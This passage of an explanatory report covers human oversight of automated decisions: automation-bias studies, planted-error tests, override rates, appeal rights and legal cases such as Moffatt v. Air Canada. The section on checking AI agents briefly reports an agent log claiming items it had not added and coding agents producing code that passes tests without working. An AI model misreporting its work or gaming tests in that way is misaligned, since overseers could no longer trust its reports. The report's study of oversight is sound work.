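The ICO's draft tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what should make them intervene and who they pass problems to, as well as what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

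For each flag, the agency should also keep the score, the threshold, the model version and the evidence the handler consulted. The file should show when the handler opened and closed it, what they decided and why. The reason should be specific enough for someone else to verify the decision, such as "Employer says March includes February's late wages, payslips agree, flag dropped" rather than "Reviewed and confirmed".

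These records can reveal automation bias, which, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, a single decision cannot prove. If payslip checks should clear about 82% of flags, a handler who clears only 10% is probably not checking. The agency should review his files, but it should never make 82% a target, because he could reach it by clearing flags at random.

Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That is too short for benefit decisions if claimants can challenge them after six months, so the agency should keep the review records for at least as long as a challenge is possible.

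### Blame without control

Suppose the handler confirms the cleaner's flag after two minutes, and she falls behind with her rent. An inquiry finds his name in the file, so he looks responsible, even though two minutes was too short to examine the case properly. Gaube and colleagues warn that blame can shift in this way from designers and organisations to individual overseers. They cite a 2019 paper by M. C. Elish on "moral crumple zones", a term that likens the overseer to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

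Too few staff is the most obvious cause of rushed reviews, and productivity targets have the same effect. A target of 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day leaves seven and a half minutes for each. Confirming a flag is quicker than investigating it, so the handler who asks the most questions will have the worst productivity figures.

Penalties for overriding the system can make confirming a flag the safest choice for a reviewer, even when he has time to check it. The earlier formula *H* ÷ (*H* + *L*) also gives the threshold that serves his own interests, if *H* is his penalty for confirming a wrong flag and *L* his penalty for dropping a right one. If managers punish a dropped fraud ten times as severely as a wrongful suspension, he protects himself by confirming any flag with more than a 9% chance of being right (1 ÷ 11). An unchecked flag has a 15% chance, so his safest choice is to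 confirm every flag unread. The imbalance may arise without formal penalties, because a missed fraud appears in the agency's accounts while many wrongly suspended claimants never complain.

The agency can correct this by having someone recheck a random sample of both confirmed and dropped flags, and by treating wrongly confirming a flag the same as wrongly dropping one. Its records should name the manager who set the staffing and the targets, and handlers need a way to report in writing that they lack time. If the agency cannot provide enough time for review, it should raise the threshold for flagging or stop suspending payments because of flags.

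## How well human reviewers catch errors

A case handler who has enough time, a set of payslips and the power to drop a flag can still approve a false flag. The best-known reason is automation bias, but people also overlook problems that the system doesn't flag, and they sometimes reject correct suggestions.

Suppose the handler rejects 30% of the false flags and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones.

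| | Right flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After this handler's review | 86 | 347 | 20% |
| After the earlier payslip check | 81 | 25 | 77% |

The reviewer saves 148 honest people from suspension, but four in five of the people whose benefit he stops are honest. He upholds 95% of correct flags and 70% of wrong ones, so his review multiplies the odds that a flag is right by about 1.4, whereas the payslip check multiplies them by 18. The 30% of wrong flags he catches is an invented figure, but radiologists did about as badly in a well-known experiment.

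### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

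| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares ratings made with right and wrong suggestions but includes none made without suggestions, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions improving the ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. In the large Swedish screening trial, radiologists who used real software found more cancers overall.

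In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for bulges in the arteries, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as a bulge. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the experiment is weak evidence that the AI's errors don't sway experts.

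A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers working unaided found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when they worked with the AI. The benefits agency runs the same risk when handlers check unflagged claims, which is another reason to hide the system's results from handlers until they have decided.

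### Doctors and faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

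Doctors offered sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference averaged 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The doctors were free to ignore the model, and only about 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

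People may accept bad advice from human experts as readily as from AI systems. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. If so, replacing the system with a human adviser would not remove the problem.

Doctors also fail to use good advice. In an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

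### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's research service tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

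The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work alone, with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or with a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told the group with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Even when an AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias.

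The AIs still changed who was chosen. Professionals working alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove the existing bias by nationality. Reviewers can therefore disagree with a system often and still pass on its bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

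In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals explained how they thought about such decisions. They put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

### When adding a person lowers accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in human review. The paper measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much the results vary. A *g* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

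Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 mostly newer papers on generative AI.

| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but on average people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The loss may depend on when the studies were done. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023. The negative figure for 2026 comes from only 54 experiments, because most of the others never tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, with only small human checks.

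The average in the 2024 analysis combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One research group ran the same experiment on several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

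People can sometimes improve the results of advanced systems too. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who saw a language model's recommendation before making inventory decisions outperformed both the model alone and people without its advice, beating the better of the two by about 10%.

An agency has to test the system alone, the claims handler alone and the two together on the same claims. It may still keep human review that lowers average accuracy if the review prevents the most harmful errors.

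### Checking the work of AI agents

An agent that browses the web may take dozens of steps, and a person checking its result has to find the one that went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people do this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft tool that shows an agent's steps and screenshots. In the first study, 12 people used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping basket, although the basket held only two of them.

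They then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Another 12 people judged finished results, half of which were wrong, using the old display for some tasks and the new one for others.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to spot an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
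| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published figures imply that people missed 11 of 24 wrong results with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with one display only because people rejected two fewer correct results. With so few participants, the true effect on accuracy could be a moderate gain or a moderate loss.

The new display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, so if the agent was mistaken, the tick was wrong too. The display made the agent's account easier to read but added no independent evidence, which may explain why people became more confident but caught no more errors.

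Professional programmers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents. Besides reviewing finished code, the developers restricted agents in advance, planned the work with them and watched them run. They found the code hard to review, and some treated passed tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for, and agents sometimes produce code that passes the tests but does not work. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed.

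### Judging before seeing the output

A handler who decides before seeing the AI's answer cannot use that answer as a starting point. Sánchez includes this practice in a description of sensible reliance on AI, in which a doctor forms a hypothesis before consulting the system. The description is conceptual, and Sánchez does not estimate the practice's effect.

A Spanish experiment gives a rough idea of how much it could help for reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of cases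 if they could see the suggestion, compared with 39% if they could not.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer could at best have prevented the errors behind the 17-point difference, which may be due to chance. The remaining errors probably arose because the case was hard or because the doctor and the AI relied on the same conversation. Likewise, a handler who judges first but looks only at the faulty tax record will make the same mistake as the system.

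Separate judgements are also useful because the agency can combine them. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI models. Groups containing both were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and models tended to make different errors.

If a handler at the benefits agency receives only flagged claims, the handler knows that the system flagged all of them. To avoid this, the agency can mix in unflagged claims and hide the scores. Adding 100 unflagged claims to the 585 flagged ones would take the handler about 33 more hours, at 20 minutes per claim. These 100 claims can also count towards the agency's random sample of unflagged claims.

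### Confidence signals

Warnings on doubtful cases could direct reviewers to likely errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this on 72 doctors with AI training. As in the earlier trial, the doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult a model, now ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

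Doctors with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is the most direct evidence for any of the remedies, but the figure is an average across sound and faulty cases, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from catching errors. Other models may also find errors inserted by a researcher more easily than errors that language models tend to share.

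In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. A signal from a separate source may work better. For example, the agency could highlight claims where the payslips and the tax record disagree, which would give the handler a fact to check.

### Explanations

An AI's explanation could help a reviewer find the faulty step, or it could make a wrong answer more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of AI output against a control group without AI. Each of 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

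Much of this gain may have come from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. In cases where its answers were equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step version had no significant effect. However, that version still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's accuracy across all cases.

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis about 30% of the time, whether they saw the step-by-step version or the plain one. When GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they accepted a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Doctors are used to such lists, and this one was meant to encourage them to consider alternatives.

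The evidence across many experiments is also mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI when it provided explanations. The newer result is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in other ways.

### Training

In Qazi's first trial, bad advice still influenced doctors who had taken a 20-hour course. All the participants had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had received only a short warning about the discriminatory AI, and they followed its recommendations as readily as those of the fair AI.

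Reviewers may also lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths that can become cancerous. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. A change in the patients could explain some of the fall. Still, the result is a reason for handlers to assess some claims without the system's help, which also keeps them able to work when it is switched off.

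### Planted errors

Managers cannot tell from ordinary work how many errors a reviewer misses, because nobody knows which cases were wrong. They can find out by mixing in cases with known answers. Dratsch and Qazi did this in their experiments, and airports do it routinely with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Suppose the agency adds 50 false flags to the handlers' queue, taken from old claims that later evidence showed to be honest. If the handlers reject 15, they have caught 30%, and their true detection rate is probably between 19% and 44%. The agency also has to add correct flags from proven frauds, because otherwise a handler who rejects everything would get a perfect score. With 50 of each, the test takes about 33 hours at 20 minutes per file. The agency can then use the two rejection rates to calculate the precision after review, which here would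 be only 20%.

The planted cases should resemble real mistakes. They should also look like current files, or handlers will recognise them and check them more carefully than usual. The agency should tell handlers that it runs such tests but not which cases are planted, and the payment software must ignore decisions on those cases. Handlers can learn their results soon afterwards, which gives them the feedback that the professionals in the Commission's experiment lacked.

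Planting errors to test reviewers works best where errors are already fairly common. Among the payslips that a second model reads, perhaps one in a hundred is wrong. If the agency made one in five wrong for a test, staff would soon become more suspicious, and the measured detection rate would be too high. Planting a few errors a week and combining the results over several months would give a better estimate.

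### What override rates show

An override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject. It depends on the quality of the system as well as on the reviewer:

override rate = precision × share of right flags rejected + (1 − precision) × share of false flags rejected

The handler who rejects 30% of false flags and 5% of right ones rejects 153 of 585 flags, or 26%. A handler who rejected 26% of flags at random would have the same rejection rate but leave precision at 15%. If the system improved until only 26% of its flags were false, the same rate could come from a perfect reviewer.

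The override rate is more informative once the agency has tested how many flags are false. Even if all 153 flags the handler rejected were false, that would be only 31% of the 495 false flags. A low override rate can therefore prove that review is failing. A high rate does not prove that review works, because the professionals in the Commission's experiment often went against the AI and still adopted part of its bias.

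The Spanish doctors often reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing its output, so agreement with a wrong output doesn't prove automation bias either. Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a safety indicator, but notes that researchers still have to validate them. Even so, a sudden change in the override rate is worth investigating. If it falls from 26% to 10% in a month, the system may have improved, or the handlers may no longer have time to check its outputs.

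### Do oversight rules protect faulty systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight role these policies give them. He argues that requiring human oversight can therefore make matters worse. The rules legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. They also shift blame to the staff who operate the system, the danger that Gaube and colleagues describe.

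The benefits agency could satisfy a simple oversight rule by using the handler whose review leaves precision at 20%. His name would be on every suspension, and 347 honest people would lose their benefit. Without the rule, the agency might have had to defend suspending people because of flags that are mostly wrong.

Green proposes requiring an agency first to justify using the algorithm at all, and then to show with evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should be able to examine the justification and the evidence before the system goes into use.

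The main reply to Green is that review can work when people have information that the system lacks. In the Commission's experiment, the professionals saw the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used, so they had little basis for correcting it. They said in interviews that they add value by assessing an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment did not let them do. The benefits handler can do this by reading payslips or calling an employer. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some indirect support, since people improved the result on tasks where they were better than the AI.

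Reviewers can be wrong about what they know. A recruiter who claims to sense an applicant's motivation may be adding a prejudice. In the Commission's experiment, the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices with or without AI. Any information a reviewer adds therefore has to be something another person can verify.

Green's demand for evidence and this reply are compatible, because an agency can test whether the information helps. If handlers reject 30% of planted false flags when they have only the tax record and 95% when they also have payslips, the agency has good reason to rely on review with payslips. If they still reject only 30% with the payslips, the agency should not treat a handler's approval of a flag as sufficient reason to suspend someone's benefit.

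## Giving people a way to challenge a wrong decision

Some wrong decisions will take effect no matter how carefully an organisation reviews them beforehand. The people affected often have the evidence needed to correct the mistake, as the cleaner does with her payslips. They need a way to show that evidence to someone who can change the decision.

### From the decision letter to compensation

The cleaner first needs to know that the agency has suspended her benefit, and why. If its letter mentions only "automated checks", she has nothing to answer. In a useful letter, the agency explains that a screening system flagged her claim because tax records show double her usual income for March, that a case handler confirmed the flag, and how she can object. She can then see at once that the figure covers two months' wages. The agency may worry that such letters will help fraudsters avoid detection,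 but it can name the figure it doubts without revealing the threshold for flagging a claim.

The letter should also state the rule that the agency applied. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) distinguishes the explanation of a decision from its justification, using the example of a bank that declines a loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. The justification is that the bank's lending policy rules out such loans, partly to protect borrowers. She can challenge the explanation by showing that the bank has the wrong figure for her debts, and the justification by arguing that the policy is unfair.

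The cleaner also needs to see the record and have it corrected at its source. If the handler corrects only her file, the next import may overwrite the correction with the tax office's figure, and the system will flag her again. Corrections often fail because each office sends the person to the other. The agency should contact the tax office itself and keep imports from overwriting the corrected entry until the tax office fixes its record.

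A person challenging a decision should be able to add evidence easily, for example by sending a photograph of a payslip. The agency should collect any evidence it can get more easily than they can, such as confirmation from their employer. Under Robodebt, people instead had to disprove debts with documents from years earlier.

The evidence then has to reach a reviewer who did not make the original decision and can reverse it. On the earlier figures, about 30 of 50 honest people who appeal will lose if the reviewer only rereads the tax record, but only two or three will lose if the reviewer checks their payslips.

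If the review takes six weeks, the cleaner goes without rent money for that long even if she wins. The agency could keep paying claimants until the reviewer decides. At 200 a week, it would risk losing 1,200 on each fraudulent claimant who appeals. If 9 fraudulent and 50 honest claimants appeal, the agency risks about 11,000, and the honest claimants receive 60,000 without having to wait for it. More fraudulent claimants might appeal just to keep the payments coming, and if all 90 did, the agency would risk 108,000. Deciding appeals within two weeks would reduce this to 36,000.

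If the reviewer upholds the suspension, the cleaner needs an outside body, such as a tribunal, that can order the agency to pay. Diakopoulos cites research on dozens of disputes over AI systems. The research found that operators may deny responsibility, play down the harm, blame their staff, withhold information or stall. A tribunal is little help if it can only make recommendations or if it hears the case after the eviction.

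Finally, the agency has to compensate her for her loss. Paying the arrears does not cover the fee her landlord charged for late rent, so she should be able to claim the fee too.

### The four UK safeguards

Since February 2026, British law has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions about people solely by automated means, provided they offer four safeguards. It previously banned such decisions except under specific conditions. *What are the ADM safeguards* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance, sets out what the regulator expects.

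| Safeguard | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Information about the decision | Explain this person's result, the factors behind it and any use of another organisation's data |
| Representations | Let the person give their view and add information the organisation missed |
| Human intervention | Have a trained person with authority to change the decision review it, including the new evidence |
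| Contest | Provide a clear process for challenging the decision |

A general privacy notice does not satisfy the first safeguard, because it describes how the system works but not what the system decided about the cleaner. When the organisation informs people of a decision, it should also tell them how to challenge it. The organisation has to provide human intervention whenever the affected person asks for it, and should keep a record of each review.

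One objection may use several of these rights at once. The organisation must act on it without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must explain the extension within the first month. None of the four safeguards pauses the decision, so the organisation could lawfully take three months to answer a claimant while her benefit is suspended.

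The safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. If a case handler was meaningfully involved in suspending the benefit, the cleaner must use the ordinary rules for benefit appeals. The ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support", which may partly explain why only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. The cleaner cannot tell from her letter how much time the handler spent on her file, so the agency should offer everyone the same way to challenge a decision, whatever it calls the system.

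### Rights to an explanation in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

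Two rulings by the EU's highest court have made these rights harder to avoid. The first, in 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Previously, a credit agency could say that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court's reasoning might also apply to a benefits agency whose handlers confirm nearly every flag.

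A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision.

This right comes from Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A company must explain its procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court can examine the material in private. Seeing the algorithm would seldom help the customer. The benefits agency could help the cleaner more by telling her that the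 system would not have flagged her if her March income had matched February's.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation, including for decisions made by people. It applies when a deployer uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A claimant could therefore ask about a fraud flag even if a handler reviewed it carefully. The article excludes critical infrastructure systems and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It does not give people a right to a new decision.

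It is unclear whether people can yet use Article 86 of the EU AI Act to demand an explanation. Under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions that do not include Article 86. But the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so nobody can demand an explanation before that date.

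People can also complain under Article 85 to the national authority that supervises AI systems. Some may not know where to complain, because several countries had still not appointed their authorities when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the July amendments. The European Union has made the Commission's AI Office responsible for some systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and has allowed it to act on complaints about them. A complaint may lead to an investigation of the provider, but the investigation does not itself restore someone's benefit.

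### Compensation for a chatbot's false statement

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how someone can recover money lost because of a chatbot's mistake. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt read in a reply from Air Canada's chatbot that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare within a week of the first booking. The airline refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel.

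Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its answer linked to the correct policy. The airline also argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this argument "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

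Rivers found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference in fares, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02. The ruling came almost 15 months after Moffatt first applied for the refund.

Moffatt's claim would have been much harder to prove without a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never submitted, so a better-prepared company might have had a stronger defence. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and the law may treat a public agency differently from a business. Still, an organisation should expect to answer for its chatbot's statements. It should let people download their conversations and should keep its own copies.

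The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

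The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data, so a patient injured because of a faulty diagnostic system could use it. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the cleaner could not use it to recover her benefit, and Moffatt could not have used it to recover the fare. It also does not cover discrimination alone. People still depend on other laws for these harms.

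### Why appeals correct few errors

Suppose the agency suspends payment to everyone who is flagged, 10% of the 495 honest people appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed. The other appeals fail because people miss a deadline or cannot find their documents. About 40 people get their benefit back and about 455 do not.

The share of people helped is the appeal rate multiplied by the success rate, which comes to 8% here. If every appeal succeeded, the agency would help only 10 more people. If half of the 495 people appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, it would help 198. The agency should therefore concentrate on making it easier to appeal, for example by accepting appeals by phone.

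Appeals are also a misleading measure of where errors occur. In the earlier example, 158 of the 495 wrongly flagged people are food couriers. If 3% of the couriers and 13% of the others appeal, the agency receives about 5 appeals from couriers and 44 from everyone else. An analyst who counted only appeals would wrongly conclude that few couriers were flagged in error.

Groups can challenge a system more effectively than individuals. Diakopoulos points out that unions and public-interest organisations have more money and information, and can sustain a challenge for longer. In the EU, consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the AI Act, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These actions are meant for consumers' disputes with businesses, so they would probably not help people claiming benefits. A single appeal can also expose a fault that affects many people,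 as Deanna Amato's case did for Robodebt, but it helps those who never complained only if the agency then reopens their cases.

### Appeals against Medicare Advantage denials

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they pay for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the most recent figures on how many people appeal.

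| | Benefits agency (invented) | Medicare Advantage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 495 wrong suspensions | 4.1 million full or partial denials |
| Share appealed | 10% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 80% | 80.7%, fully or partly |
| Share of the starting group corrected | 8% | 9% |

Despite the similar results, everyone in the agency's group was wrongly treated, whereas many of the insurers' denials may have been right. Insurers reversed about 380,000 denials and left about 3.7 million in place. Even if every reversal corrected an error, anywhere from 9% to 98% of the denials could have been wrong, because nobody reviewed the 88.5% that patients and doctors did not appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume the 80.7% reversal rate on appeal would hold for the rest. KFF adds that insurers may have reversed some denials because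 the appeal supplied documents missing from the original request, in which case the denial may have been correct given what the insurer had.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer figures, for 2025. Six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The share reversed varied by insurer, from 40% to over 90%. These figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent appeals, so they do not show that appeals have become less successful since 2024. Insurers also did not have to publish the number of appeals, so it is impossible to calculate how many patients appeals helped.

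### The disputed role of nH Predict

These figures cover all denials, however the insurer reached them, so none of them measures errors by AI. A widely repeated claim that an insurer's AI has a "90% error rate" comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth by patients and the estates of deceased patients. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used a model called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care. The model predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing them with earlier patients.

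The plaintiffs infer the 90% figure from the share of denials that insurers or judges reversed on appeal, and they state that share only as their belief. They also say that about 0.2% of patients appeal, a figure taken from a report on a different insurance market. On those figures, patients would appeal 2 of every 1,000 denials and usually win both, but we would learn nothing about the other 998.

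The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth refused to show patients their nH Predict reports, claiming the reports were proprietary. They say the company requested new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal so that it could restart the process, which, if true, means patients could lose care even after winning repeated appeals.

UnitedHealth denies that the model makes these decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), only doctors can deny care, and they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. Nurses and therapists use the model to plan discharges and to help schedule reviews of whether a stay is still necessary. Even on this account, the model could influence when a patient faces a possible denial. The complaint alleges much more direct pressure, including a target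 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims, leaving the question of whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. According to HMP Global's *It’s Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026), the court later ordered the company to hand over internal documents about nH Predict, but did not rule on who is right. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

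### Appeals or automatic review

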